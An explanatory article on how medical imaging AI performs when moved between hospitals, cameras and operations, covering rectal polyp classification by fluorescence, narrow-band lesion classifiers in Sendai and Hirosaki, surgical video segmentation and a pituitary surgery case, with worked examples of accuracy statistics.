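In *Surgeon assessment of significant rectal polyps using white light endoscopy alone*, Hardy, Moynihan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 32 polyps. Its accuracy by region was 91.7% in cross-validation. They then tested it on 14 new polyps, seven benign and seven malignant. It classified 12 correctly (86%) and missed no cancers. With so few polyps, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 96%.

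Both errors were false alarms, and both had plausible physical causes. One polyp lay close to the anus, where the tube that holds the instruments pressed on the tissue. The other had grown back after an earlier removal, which had probably disturbed the blood flow. Both polyps contained high-grade dysplasia and, by the Dutch paper's criteria, should have been removed in one piece anyway, so the false alarms would probably have done little harm.

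### Thirty-two surgeons and 14 polyps

Hardy and colleagues showed ordinary white-light video of the same 14 polyps to 32 surgeons who each performed more than 100 colonoscopies a year. On average, the surgeons were right 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The most senior surgeons did no better than the group as a whole.

The surgeons' confidence did not predict whether they were right (the correlation was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship). More experienced surgeons were slightly more confident. Widespread agreement did not guarantee a correct answer either. More than 90% of the surgeons gave the same answer on three of the polyps, but that answer was wrong for two, including a benign polyp that 31 of the 32 surgeons called cancer.

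The gap between 49% and 86% exaggerates the software's advantage. The researchers had chosen polyps whose appearance was ambiguous, and each of the seven cancers had been missed by at least one biopsy. This made the test hard for anyone judging by eye, but not necessarily for software that measures blood flow. The surgeons did not have the dye recordings and could not feel the polyp, inject fluid to check whether it lifted, or use narrow-band imaging, a coloured light that brings out surface vessels. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias and say the surgeons' accuracy does not represent this kind of surgery as a whole.

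### The six-centre study

Larger groups of patients gave weaker results. *Predicting cancer in rectal neoplasia using artificial intelligence and fluorescence angiography*, a 2025 conference abstract by Boland, Mac Aonghusa and colleagues, reports on 100 patients from several European centres. The team excluded patients with an earlier removal and those whose polyp lay too low to be visible with the tube in place, much the same circumstances that had caused the two earlier false alarms. On unseen cases, the software's accuracy was 80%, with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 63%. These percentages would fit a test group of only 25 patients, 17 of them with cancer.

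The largest study so far, *Artificial intelligence classification of rectal neoplasia by endoscopic fluorescence perfusion analysis* (Boland, MacAonghusa and colleagues, 2026), has 190 usable recordings from 182 patients at six cancer centres. Another 19 patients agreed to take part but are not in the usable dataset. Even in the usable recordings, the software tracked an average of only 74.7% of the marked regions. The percentage varied widely between recordings (standard deviation 25.3 points), so in some the software must have failed to track at least half the regions.

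The base model was right 61.1% of the time, and a second version was right 62.6% of the time. The second version included the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which measures how uneven the signal is. The table compares both with the usual methods. The last two columns are calculated from each method's sensitivity and specificity, assuming that 57.9% of patients have cancer, as in the study.

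| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Chance of cancer after "cancer" | Chance of cancer after "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 70.8% | 100% | 81.7% | 100% | 29% |
| MRI | 85.4% | 44.1% | 72.7% | 68% | 31% |
| Expert surgeons | 79.1% | 80.0% | 79.5% | 84% | 26% |
| Base model | 77.6% | 39.8% | 61.1% | 64% | 44% |
| Model with variation | 73.5% | 48.2% | 62.6% | 66% | 43% |
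| Base model plus clinical data | 86.0% | 71.1% | 79.5% | 80% | 21% |

Diagnosing cancer in every patient would have been correct 57.9% of the time, only three percentage points below the base model's accuracy. The model labelled 78% of the cancers and 60% of the benign polyps as cancer, so it did distinguish between the two groups somewhat, but not enough to be much help with an individual patient.

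The clinical data in the last row were MRI results and the clinicians' predictions before surgery. Adding them raised the model's accuracy to 79.5%, the same as the expert surgeons alone. The combined model had higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the surgeons, which might suit a hospital mainly concerned with missing cancers. But its improvement over the base model does not show that the dye contributed anything, because the clinicians' predictions were already good. To find out, researchers would have to compare the combined model with one that used only the MRI results and the predictions.

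### What one result tells a surgeon

The base model's predictive values can be worked out from an example of 1,000 patients, 579 of whom have cancer. The model correctly classifies 449 of those 579 (77.6%) and misses 130. Of the 421 patients with benign polyps, it correctly classifies 168 (39.8%) and wrongly classifies 253 as having cancer.

Chance of cancer after "cancer" = 449 / (449 + 253) = 64%

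Chance of cancer after "benign" = 130 / (130 + 168) = 44%

Patients like these have a 58% chance of cancer before the test. A positive result raises it to 64%, and a negative result lowers it to 44%. Neither result is enough to decide the operation, and few surgeons would remove a polyp in pieces if it had a 44% chance of containing cancer.

The study's percentages do not all fit the same number of cancers. The surgeons' results fit 110 cancers and 80 benign polyps, which matches the stated 57.9%. The base model's results fit 107 cancers and 83 benign polyps, with 83 of the cancers and 33 of the polyps classified correctly. On those counts, 83 of the model's 133 cancer predictions were right (62%) and 24 of its 57 benign predictions were wrong (42%). Both percentages are about two points lower than those above, which makes no practical difference.

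A surgeon would normally also have a biopsy result. In this study, a positive biopsy established that the tumour was cancer, but a negative one still left a 29% chance of cancer. If the software's errors were unrelated to the biopsy's, a "benign" answer would lower that chance to about 18% and a "cancer" answer would raise it to about 34%. That is more useful, but a surgeon who would remove the polyp in one piece at 34% might well do the same at 18%.

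The values would also change in a clinic with fewer cancers. UCD gives 10% as the minimum cancer rate for large polyps that look benign. At that rate, a "cancer" answer would raise a patient's chance of having cancer to only 13%, and a "benign" answer would lower it to 6%.

### Why accuracy fell

Distribution shift may well have contributed to the software's worse results on images from outside the first hospital, since the signal depends on the camera and on how staff inject the dye. But too much else changed between the studies to blame the shift alone, so this is a less clear example than the breast cancer network's failure on a portable microscope.

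The patients were different, as the results of the other methods show.

| Test | Software accuracy | Surgeons' accuracy | Biopsy sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 selected polyps (2024) | 86% | 49% | 0% |
| 100 patients (2025) | 80% | Not given | 23% |
| Six centres (2026) | 61% | 79.5% | 71% |

Biopsies detected none of the cancers in the first group and 71% in the last. The near-infrared camera cannot explain this difference, because biopsies do not use it. Biopsies detected none in the first group because the researchers had chosen cancers that a biopsy had missed. The later groups probably contained more cancers that had reached the surface, where forceps and surgeons can find them. Such cancers are not necessarily easier to identify from the dye. The surgeons' task also changed, from judging short videos of polyps from patients they did not know to giving an opinion on patients at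 surgery.

The software also differed between the studies. The 2024 classifier used features such as time to peak, slope and the average timing of the brightness. The six-centre study trained its own models and tried the coefficient of variation as an extra feature, so it was not an external validation of the earlier classifier. If the training data included recordings from all six centres, the shift between training and testing may have been small.

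Alternatively, the software may never have been as good as it first appeared. An accuracy of 61% is close to the lower end of the confidence interval for the 14 polyps. UCD also warns that the large share of cancers in an earlier group of patients may have inflated the software's accuracy. It links the errors in that group to incomplete views, earlier removals and scarring, all of which could occur with the same camera and surgeon.

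Researchers could separate the causes by running the 2024 classifier unchanged on the six-centre recordings and comparing its accuracy between hospitals, cameras and kinds of patient. They could also train a new model on recordings from five hospitals and test it on the sixth, repeating this for each hospital. If accuracy were much lower at the omitted hospitals than on new patients from the training hospitals, differences between hospitals would be a likely cause. If it were equally low at both, the dye curves might not contain enough information to classify the tumours.

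### Trials during surgery

CLASSICA has three studies. The first tests whether the method works at different hospitals, and according to CORDIS, researchers had collected and analysed more than 150 procedures for it by the end of April 2025. The second, in which the software guides a biopsy during the operation, had begun at the Mater hospital in Dublin, where surgeons had used the software on the first patients. The third, in which the software would assist with removing the polyp, was still in preparation. Decentrialz, a site that lists clinical trials, still showed the first study as recruiting in 2026.

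Guiding a biopsy is a sensible first use for software with this record. The software only has to point to the most suspicious part of the polyp, and a pathologist still makes the diagnosis. Pointing to the wrong place does the patient little harm if the surgeon also takes the usual samples, but a surgeon who trusted the software enough to skip them could miss a cancer that an ordinary biopsy would have found.

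Boland, McEntee and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol for CLASSICA software as medical device trial*, plan to enrol up to 127 patients at seven centres in five countries. The trial will compare the software's classifications with ordinary biopsies and with the pathologist's examination of the removed polyp. The second comparison matters more, because a biopsy and the software can both miss the same cancer. If 58% of the patients have cancer, the trial can measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within roughly nine percentage points.

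The version for operating rooms is also meant to prevent some of the recording problems. Arctur, the Slovenian company that helped develop it, says in its *CLASSICA project publication* (2025) that the software selects regions automatically and gives live alerts about image quality. Arctur does not say what triggers an alert. A warning that the camera has moved or the polyp has left the view would let the surgeon correct the problem while the dye is still flowing. But a sharp, steady recording of a scarred polyp might not trigger a warning, even though scarring is a known cause of error.

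For now, the method also requires a rigid camera, which reaches only the rectum, and patients are usually under general anaesthetic. *A novel flexible near-infrared endoscopic device* (Gallagher, Malallah and colleagues, 2025) describes a flexible probe that fits a colonoscope, combined with software that analyses the whole view. The probe could bring the test forward to the patient's first examination. However, it would also be a new camera, used on patients who are less likely to have cancer than the surgical groups that supplied the training recordings.

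## Classifying bowel lesions at a second hospital

CLASSICA's software needs several minutes of video, but many classifiers for bowel lesions use still images. In *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions*, Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images from Sendai Open Hospital in Japan and tested them on images from Hirosaki University Hospital. Both hospitals used the same endoscope models and video system, yet the networks misclassified most of the lesion tissue from Hirosaki. A quality filter designed in Sendai discarded some of that tissue, so it would never have reached the networks.

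Both hospitals used narrow-band imaging, which replaces the endoscope's white light with narrow bands of blue and green. *A narrative review*, an overview of the technique, lists the blue band at 415 nanometres. Blood absorbs both colours strongly, so vessels near the surface stand out against the lining. Tumours alter the pattern of these vessels, which helps doctors judge how advanced a lesion is.

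### Four categories, two treatments

Shimizu, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) built the original Sendai classifier, described in *A trial deep learning-based model for four-class histologic classification of colonic tumor*. Its four categories are based on what pathologists found in the removed lesions.

| Category | What the pathologist finds | Usual treatment in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Low-grade dysplasia | Mildly abnormal cells in the lining | Endoscopic removal |
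| High-grade dysplasia | Severely abnormal cells, or cancer, still within the lining | Endoscopic removal |
| Superficially invasive cancer | Cancer less than 1 mm into the layer below | Endoscopic removal in one piece |
| Deeply invasive cancer | Cancer more than 1 mm into that layer | Surgery to remove part of the bowel and nearby lymph nodes |

The 1 mm limit matters because an endoscopist can cut out a lesion but cannot reach the lymph nodes outside the bowel. *Japanese Society for Cancer of the Colon and Rectum (JSCCR) guidelines 2024* (Kinugasa, Uehara and colleagues, 2025) recommends endoscopic removal for cancers that have grown only slightly beyond the lining, if there is little risk that they have reached the nodes. Among the 560 patients in *Comparative prediction of lymph node metastasis in pT1 colorectal cancer* (Tanino, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024), cancer had reached the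 nodes in 1 of the 166 with shallower invasion (0.6%) and 44 of the 394 with deeper invasion (11%).

About nine in ten patients with deeper invasion had no cancer in their lymph nodes. Under American and European guidelines, doctors don't consider depth when deciding whether a patient needs surgery after endoscopic removal. Earlier studies cited by Tanino and colleagues found a 1.2% to 3.4% rate of spread when depth was the only warning sign. A classifier that estimates depth is therefore most useful where doctors follow the Japanese rule.

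Under that rule, confusing the two grades of dysplasia seldom changes the treatment much. If the software labels a deep cancer as something milder, the patient may have it removed endoscopically and then need surgery anyway. The opposite error could lead surgeons to remove part of the bowel unnecessarily.

### The first hospital's results

Shimizu and colleagues collected 1,390 images of 210 lesions. They cut each image into overlapping patches 128 pixels wide, starting a new patch every 32 pixels, and trained a network to classify the patches. To classify a whole image, the software compared the area covered by each category's patches with a hand-drawn outline of the lesion and chose the category that matched best.

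| Category | Patches correct | Images correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low-grade dysplasia | 87.6% | 98.3% |
| High-grade dysplasia | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| Superficially invasive cancer | 90.7% | 96.4% |
| Deeply invasive cancer | 92.9% | 99.2% |

Nomiya and colleagues give the range for images as 98.3% to 99.2%, which leaves out the lower figure for superficial cancers.

These results are weak evidence of how well the network would classify new lesions. The researchers divided the patches at random into three parts, trained the network on two and tested it on the third. A patch in the middle of an image has four neighbours that each share three-quarters of its area. The chance that none of the four was in the training data is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81, so the network had trained on a near-copy of almost every test patch. The results for whole images have the same problem because they depend on the patches.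 Nomiya and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and decline to use the Sendai results as a benchmark.

### A filter that discarded visible lesions

Endoscope images contain glare, shadow and blur, so the software discards poor patches before classification. Each patch has 16,384 pixels, each with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. Under the Sendai rules, the software discarded a patch as too dark if more than 10% of its pixels had a red value below 50, and as glare if more than 5% had a green value above 250. For blur, the 2026 study replaced Sendai's original measure with the Tenengrad, which is high when brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels, and the software discarded patches that scored below 5,000.

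In the Hirosaki images, these rules removed patches of lesion that experienced endoscopists could clearly identify. The researchers chose looser brightness rules by eye. The new rules take the highest of each pixel's three colour values and discard a patch if that value is below 50 in more than 10% of its pixels or above 250 in more than 30%.

To see the difference, suppose a patch shows a lesion with many deeper vessels, which tend to look cyan in narrow-band images. Cyan contains much green and blue but little red, so a typical vessel pixel might have red, green and blue values of 40, 120 and 125.

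| Check | Sendai rules | Looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dark pixels | 15% (limit 10%): discard | 1% (limit 10%): keep |
| Glare | 2% (limit 5%): keep | 3% (limit 30%): keep |
| Sharpness | 7,000 (minimum 5,000): keep | 7,000 (minimum 5,000): keep |

A person would not call this patch dark, but the Sendai rule discards it because the rule checks only the red value. The network never receives the patch, and the accuracy figure covers only the patches that remain, so the missing patch is not counted as an error. A hospital that checked only accuracy would miss the problem, so it should also measure how much lesion tissue the filter removes.

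The looser rules increased the number of Hirosaki lesion patches by 26%, from 39,859 to 50,064, but the number of Sendai lesion patches by only 7%. The blur limit stayed the same, so the comparison cannot show whether that limit also discarded useful patches.

The researchers also found that the software had failed to link two Hirosaki images to their hand-drawn outlines, in one case because the file name had an extra suffix. That image was one of only 36 from Hirosaki that showed a deep cancer.

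### The Sendai networks in Hirosaki

Nomiya and colleagues report the Hirosaki results only with the looser filter and the corrected links. They tested three Sendai networks, one from each round of training, and averaged the results. The networks classified 71.1% of all patches correctly, but 65% of the patches showed normal background, so labeling every patch as background would have been correct 65% of the time. The networks correctly classified only 37% of the patches that showed a lesion.

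Most of the errors were lesions wrongly labelled as high-grade dysplasia. The networks gave this label to 62% of low-grade patches, 68% of superficial cancer patches and 44% of deep cancer patches. High-grade dysplasia was also the most common lesion category in the Sendai data, making up 62% of lesion patches. The networks may have defaulted to it when the images were unfamiliar, although the training method gave rarer categories extra weight to discourage this.

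Combining patches cancelled scattered errors in the brain tumour system, but it would not help much here, because most patches from a superficial cancer get the same wrong label. The researchers did not test whole images or lesions in Hirosaki. They also left out patches that straddled a lesion's edge, which a live system would have to handle.

Although the two hospitals used the same equipment, doctors took 21% of the Sendai images at high magnification, compared with 0.8% in Hirosaki. A patch is always 128 pixels wide, so it covers less tissue in a magnified image, and the vessels in it look larger.

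Processor settings can also change the image. In *Impact of standard enhancement settings of endoscopy systems on performance*, Jong, Kusters and colleagues (2025) used software to reproduce one set of narrow-band polyp images at 16 sharpness and contrast settings available on a single processor. Across these settings, a classifier's specificity ranged from 45% to 63% and its sensitivity from 78% to 85%. Hospital technicians usually choose the setting, and many endoscopists may not know what it is. Nomiya and colleagues did not compare the two hospitals' settings, so a difference in settings is only a possible cause of the errors in Hirosaki.

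### Measuring the gap between hospitals

To check whether the looser filter had made the two sets of images more alike, Nomiya and colleagues compared the features that the Sendai networks computed from them. They used a statistic called the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = S(Sendai, Sendai) + S(Hirosaki, Hirosaki) − 2 × S(Sendai, Hirosaki)

Each S is the average similarity between patches from the two places named. The similarity of two patches is e^(−d²/2m²), where d is the distance between their features and m is the median distance over all pairs. It is 1 for identical features and 0.61 for a pair at the median distance. If similarity averaged 0.70 within each hospital and 0.62 between them, MMD² would be 0.70 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.16. If the hospital made no difference, MMD² would be close to 0.

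With the looser filter, the values ranged from 0.047 for background to 0.185 for superficial cancer. The values for the four lesion categories were 2% to 12% lower than with the Sendai rules. The looser filter restored lost patches but did not make the hospitals' images much more alike.

The high values for invasive cancers are hard to interpret because Hirosaki had only 11 superficial cancers and 8 deep ones. Two groups that small would differ even if they came from the same hospital. Comparing separate groups of Sendai lesions would show how much of the gap to expect by chance, but the researchers do not report such a comparison.

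### Training on Hirosaki's images

The researchers then trained networks on Hirosaki's 469 images of 402 lesions. They describe this as site-specific fine-tuning, but they started from a network trained on everyday photographs, so nothing learned in Sendai carried over. It is therefore unknown whether further training of the Sendai networks would have worked better.

This time they kept all patches from a lesion together when dividing the data for three-fold cross-validation, with 134 lesions in each part. That prevents the overlap that spoiled the Sendai test, although two lesions from the same patient could still be split between the training and test data.

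| Category | Sendai lesions | Hirosaki lesions | Sendai networks correct | Hirosaki networks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | | | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 53 | 257 | 20.4% | 65.4% |
| High-grade dysplasia | 120 | 126 | 67.5% | 41.7% |
| Superficially invasive cancer | 20 | 11 | 3.6% | 17.5% |
| Deeply invasive cancer | 17 | 8 | 30.1% | 16.0% |

Both accuracy columns refer to Hirosaki patches. Overall accuracy rose from 71.1% to 77.0%, and accuracy on lesion patches rose from 37% to 42%. The largest gain was in low-grade dysplasia, and Hirosaki had many more examples of it than Sendai. Deep cancer became harder to detect, perhaps because each Hirosaki network had only five or six deep cancers to train on.

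The local networks missed more deep cancer, but they wrongly labelled fewer patches from the other lesions as deep cancer (5%, down from 10%). They used the "deeply invasive" label less than half as often, so part of the change may come from a different balance between misses and false alarms. When the local networks labelled a patch deeply invasive, they were right 28% of the time, and neither version is fit to decide who needs surgery.

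Deep invasion is also hard for specialists to recognise. Sakamoto, Mizuguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Concordance Using Japan Narrow‐band Imaging Expert Team Classification*, showed magnified images of 150 lesions to 27 specialists who had helped develop the Japanese classification. The category meant for deep cancer had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 94%. These figures are not directly comparable with the networks' because many of the lesions were difficult cases and the specialists judged lesions instead of patches.

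Networks trained and tested in Hirosaki still misclassified 58% of lesion patches, compared with 63% for the Sendai networks, which also weakens the case that the change of hospital caused most of the errors. The task may be too hard for this method with so few lesions. Testing the Sendai networks on new Sendai lesions would help to settle this by giving a fair baseline for measuring the drop in performance.

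Other narrow-band imaging classifiers have lost less performance on external images. The review *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification* lists one whose AUC fell from 94.3% on internal images to 84.5% on external ones.

### The cost of a local version

Each training run took less than half an hour, so computing is a small part of the work. The hospital also needs pathology results and a hand-drawn outline for every lesion. Training produces new software with different errors, so the hospital needs to test it, and regulators may need to review it. The Sendai results do not establish its accuracy, and the researchers have not tested it on later Hirosaki patients.

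The study did not test the Hirosaki networks in Sendai either, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, they would lose there. Sendai would lose no accuracy by keeping its own networks, but the two hospitals would then be using different software, and evidence about one hospital's software would not automatically apply to the other's.

A fresh test takes longer when a category is rare. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 deep cancers. Hirosaki's eight came from 33 months of patients. If those were all its suitable cases, the hospital would need about 20 years to collect 60, and it would probably have replaced its endoscopes by then. Pooling cases from several hospitals would be faster but would not show how well the software works in Hirosaki.

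Developers can avoid some of this by training the original classifier on more kinds of image. When Jong and colleagues retrained theirs on images converted to the full range of processor settings, the spread in sensitivity shrank from 7 percentage points to 2. The spread in specificity shrank from 18 to 8, though that change could be due to chance. Like deliberately degrading the breast tissue images, this method covers only differences that developers can imitate, and it would not provide the missing examples of deep cancer.

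## Recognising instruments and anatomy in surgical video

The bowel classifiers in Sendai and Hirosaki worked on still images that a doctor had chosen to take. In keyhole surgery the camera runs throughout the operation, so software also has to handle instruments crossing the view, moving organs, and backgrounds that differ between types of operation. A Japanese team trained a network to outline three instruments in bowel operations, and it did far worse on the same instruments in gallbladder operations, where the background differed but the make of camera was the same.

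### Labels for frames, boxes and pixels

The least detailed software gives each frame one label, such as the current stage of the operation. Danyal Khan, a surgeon who works on the London pituitary software, suggests in The National's *UCL surgeons pioneer AI-aided brain tumour operation* (2026) that software trained on experts' videos could show a trainee when an expert would probably move on to the next stage. Other programs draw a box around each object, which shows roughly where it is but not its exact outline.

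Segmentation labels every pixel, which shows where the edge of each object lies. Semantic segmentation gives the same label to all pixels of one kind, so two crossed forceps become a single shape, while instance segmentation labels each pair separately. In the operating room, the software draws the result over the live picture. LNWH's *Eureka moment for surgeon*, from a London hospital trust, describes a system that coloured nerves and connective tissue while a surgeon removed part of a patient's bowel. The surgeon compared it to having an extra arm, which suggests that it felt useful but doesn't show how accurate it was.

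### Scoring an outline

To score an outline, researchers compare it with one that a person has drawn on the same frame. Intersection over union (IoU), which Hollon and colleagues used to score their brain tumour maps, divides the area inside both outlines by the area inside at least one. If X is the person's area and Y is the software's,

IoU = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The Dice score divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas:

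Dice = 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|)

IoU and Dice are both 0% when the outlines do not overlap and 100% when they match exactly. In between, Dice is always higher, because it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). An IoU of 50% corresponds to a Dice score of 67%, so a system can look better simply because its developers reported Dice.

Small errors lower both measures more on thin structures than on wide ones. For example, if the software draws an outline of the right shape but 5 pixels too far to one side, it scores worse on a thin structure.

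| | Width | Shared width | Width covered by either | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument shaft | 40 pixels | 35 | 45 | 78% | 88% |
| Narrow duct | 10 pixels | 5 | 15 | 33% | 50% |

The error is 5 pixels in both rows, so a low score for a duct may mean only that the duct is narrow, although an error of that size may also matter more there. Neither measure shows where the error lies. An outline that is slightly too small all round can have the same IoU as one that extends over an artery, although the second error is much more dangerous.

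Average precision measures how well the software finds objects. The software gives each outline a confidence score, and the researchers check the outlines from most to least confident. An outline counts as correct if it overlaps a real object by more than a set amount. At each correct outline, the researchers record the precision, which is the share of outlines so far that were correct. They then average these values over all the real objects, counting zero for each object the software missed.

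For example, a set of frames contains four instruments, and the software draws four outlines. From most to least confident, the outlines are correct, correct, wrong and correct, so one instrument is missed. The precision at the three correct outlines is 100%, 100% and 75%, and the missed instrument counts as 0%, so the average precision is (100 + 100 + 75 + 0) / 4 = 69%. Mean average precision is the average of this figure across all kinds of object.

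### Changing the camera, the forceps and the operation

Kitaguchi, Fujino and colleagues (2022), in *Limited generalizability of single deep neural network for surgical instrument segmentation*, trained a network on 4,074 images from 85 keyhole bowel operations. Each image showed at least one of three instruments: ultrasonic shears, an electrocautery tool (which cuts and seals with an electric current) and one model of grasping forceps. All the videos came from an Olympus camera system. Fourteen people without medical training outlined the instruments, and surgeons checked every outline.

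The researchers kept all images from each operation in the same set, which avoided the overlap that inflated the Sendai results. They counted an outline as correct only if its IoU was above 75%. On ten new bowel operations with the same camera and instruments, the network had a mean average precision of 94.1% and a mean IoU of 88.7%. They then changed one condition at a time.

| What changed | Operations | Images | Average precision | IoU |
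|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 369 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Stryker camera | 2 | 40 | 89.3% | 60.8% |
| Karl Storz camera | 3 | 63 | 83.9% | 73.5% |
| Maryland forceps | 1 | 31 | 71.5% | 67.8% |
| Croce-Olmi forceps | 1 | 74 | 75.6% | 59.2% |
| Needle holder | 1 | 19 | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Stomach operation | 5 | 65 | 78.2% | 56.5% |
| Gallbladder operation | 5 | 81 | 46.8% | 30.0% |
| Liver operation | 6 | 77 | 51.3% | 31.9% |

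Mean average precision fell to 86.6% with the new cameras, 77.2% with the new forceps and 58.8% with the new operations. Kitaguchi and colleagues attribute the cameras' effect to a slight but visible difference in colour, and the operations' effect to the background. A network learns to recognise an instrument partly from its surroundings, and one trained only on bowel surgery has had little training in distinguishing a metal shaft from the surface of a liver. This explanation is plausible, since the two worst results came from operations on or beside the liver. But surgeons may also hold the instruments at different angles and distances in those operations, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that from the effect of the background.

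The two measures give conflicting results for the Stryker camera. Average precision cannot exceed the share of instruments found, so the network must have outlined at least 89% of them with an IoU above 75%. Even if it missed all the others, the mean IoU would be at least 67%, but the reported figure is 60.8%. The mean probably also counts false outlines, which barely affect average precision if the network gives them low confidence scores. If so, the main effect of the Stryker camera may have been to make the network outline instruments where there were none.

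The test of new forceps is unusual because the researchers counted a wrong label as correct. The network had no label for a needle holder, so they checked whether it would label one as the forceps it had been trained on. That is a success if the software only has to follow the tip of whatever the surgeon is holding. But if it has to detect when the surgeon has started stitching, calling a needle holder forceps is the same error as naming an unfamiliar hip implant after the nearest known design.

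Each new type of forceps appeared in only one operation, and the Stryker camera in only two, so the order within each group of results could easily be due to chance. The researchers trained the network five times with different random starting points and averaged the results, which reduces random variation from training but not from the choice of patients filmed. They also excluded blurred or misty images and those that didn't show the instrument clearly, so even the 94.1% result applies only to clear images.

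This experiment is old by the field's standards, and its training method did little to prevent the failure. The only artificial variation in the training images was horizontal and vertical flipping, which does not prepare a network for a change of colour. More recent systems have performed better at new hospitals. Zhang and colleagues' stomach-surgery system, for example, did as well at other hospitals as at its own, although with a familiar camera system and the same kind of operation.

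### Removing a hospital's colours

Developers can collect video from many hospitals, as Kitaguchi and colleagues recommend, but outlining the instruments and anatomy by hand is slow, and privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing video. In *RobustSurg* (2025), Ali, Richards and colleagues tried to make a network trained on one collection of gallbladder surgery videos work at other hospitals without using any images from them.

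Their method treats an image as a combination of content (the shapes of organs and instruments) and style (colour, brightness and texture), and tries to remove the style. It starts with instance normalisation. For each feature, the software takes the values across one image, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose a feature responds to red, and three parts of an image have values of 2, 4 and 9. A camera with a warmer tint adds 3 to each, giving 5, 7 and 12. The mean rises from 5 to 8, so subtracting it leaves −3, −1 and 4 in both cases. The standard deviation is also the same in both cases, so normalisation removes the effect of the tint.

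Normalisation subtracts extra red whether the camera produces warm colours or the view is full of blood, and the network may rely on that red to recognise what is in the image. RobustSurg therefore adds a step called restitution, which puts back the part of the removed information that helps to separate the categories. Correlations between features also carry colour and texture, so a further step compares each training image with an altered copy and suppresses the correlations associated with style.

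To test RobustSurg, Ali and colleagues outlined eight categories in gallbladder videos from two other surgical centres. RobustSurg improved the mean IoU by nearly 23% over DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network, and by 10% to 32% over other recent methods. They also trained it on polyp images taken in white light and tested it on images taken in narrow-band light, which changes the colours much more than a new camera does. In that test, it improved on DeepLabv3+ by nearly 22% and on a recent competitor by nearly 11%.

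These gains do not show that RobustSurg outlines anatomy accurately enough for surgery. If DeepLabv3+ had an IoU of 40% at the new centres, a gain of 23% would raise it to 49% if relative, or to 63% if measured in percentage points. Both are well below the 88.7% that Kitaguchi and colleagues' network reached for instruments under familiar conditions, although organs have vaguer edges and usually score lower. The gallbladder test also changed only the hospital, not the operation. In the 2022 experiment, changing the operation did more harm than changing the camera, and removing a tint would not teach a network to recognise an unfamiliar organ.

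### The bile duct and the cystic duct

Gallbladder surgery is a natural use for anatomy software because cutting the wrong duct can be so serious. Bile flows from the liver to the intestine through the bile duct, and the cystic duct is a short side branch that connects the gallbladder to it. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon must cut the cystic duct. But pulling on the gallbladder can bring the two ducts into line, and the surgeon may then cut the bile duct by mistake. Bile can leak into the abdomen or back up into the liver, and the patient may need a major operation to repair the damage.

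According to Ali and colleagues, bile duct injury was rarer in open surgery. They link it partly to how people interpret what they see on a screen, since a surgeon who expects to see the cystic duct may mistake the bile duct for it. Reaching the critical view of safety before cutting is meant to prevent this mistake. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) notes that surgeons still often fail to reach this view, and describes a platform intended to assess it during the operation.

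Software can help by outlining the ducts or by judging whether the surgeon has reached the critical view of safety. The surgical society SAGES organised a competition on the second task, and thirteen international teams took part. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (2025) reports that the teams improved both performance and robustness to varied conditions by up to 17% compared with the best earlier methods, and cut calibration error by more than 80%.

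The 17% figures are relative, so a score of 60% would rise to about 70%. "Up to" means they are the best results among thirteen teams, and the team that did best on one measure may not have done best on another. The improvement in calibration could be the most useful of the three to a surgeon. If a system's stated probabilities were wrong by 10 percentage points on average, an 80% reduction would bring that down to 2 points. A surgeon who sees "60% likely" could then trust the figure and go on clearing tissue before cutting anything.

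An average over many operations can hide poor results in the patients who most need help. Suppose software judges the view correctly in 95% of ordinary operations but in only 50% of those with severe inflammation, which make up one operation in ten. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, even though it does no better than chance in the hard cases. Developers need to report results separately for severe inflammation, heavy bleeding, smoke and unusual ducts, and to include enough cases of each. Cosma and colleagues found too few difficult cases in the gallbladder research, and the robot experiment with fog, fake blood and dim light tested only instrument recognition.

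### The pituitary operation in London

The pituitary operation that newspapers reported in August 2026 took place in May, on a tumour 11 mm across, according to TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026). University College London (UCL) developed the software used in the operation. According to UCL's statement, reprinted by Human Progress, it highlights critical structures at the base of the brain and helps the team identify areas to avoid. Iraola Iribarren (2026) gives a similar account in *AI guides live brain surgery in the UK to save patient's sight*.

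The research team's own paper, *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), describes something more limited than the news coverage did. It reports on eight unnamed patients. The first, a 48-year-old man, appears to be the patient in the news, who was the same age. In his operation the software outlined only the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland. It did not outline nerves or blood vessels, and it wrongly marked part of the area over a carotid artery as sella.

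This kind of error is dangerous because surgeons reach the pituitary through the nose and open the bone at the sella, which has a carotid artery on either side. Khan and colleagues call the sella the "go-zone" and the carotid arteries "no-go" regions, so the software had marked part of a no-go region as safe.

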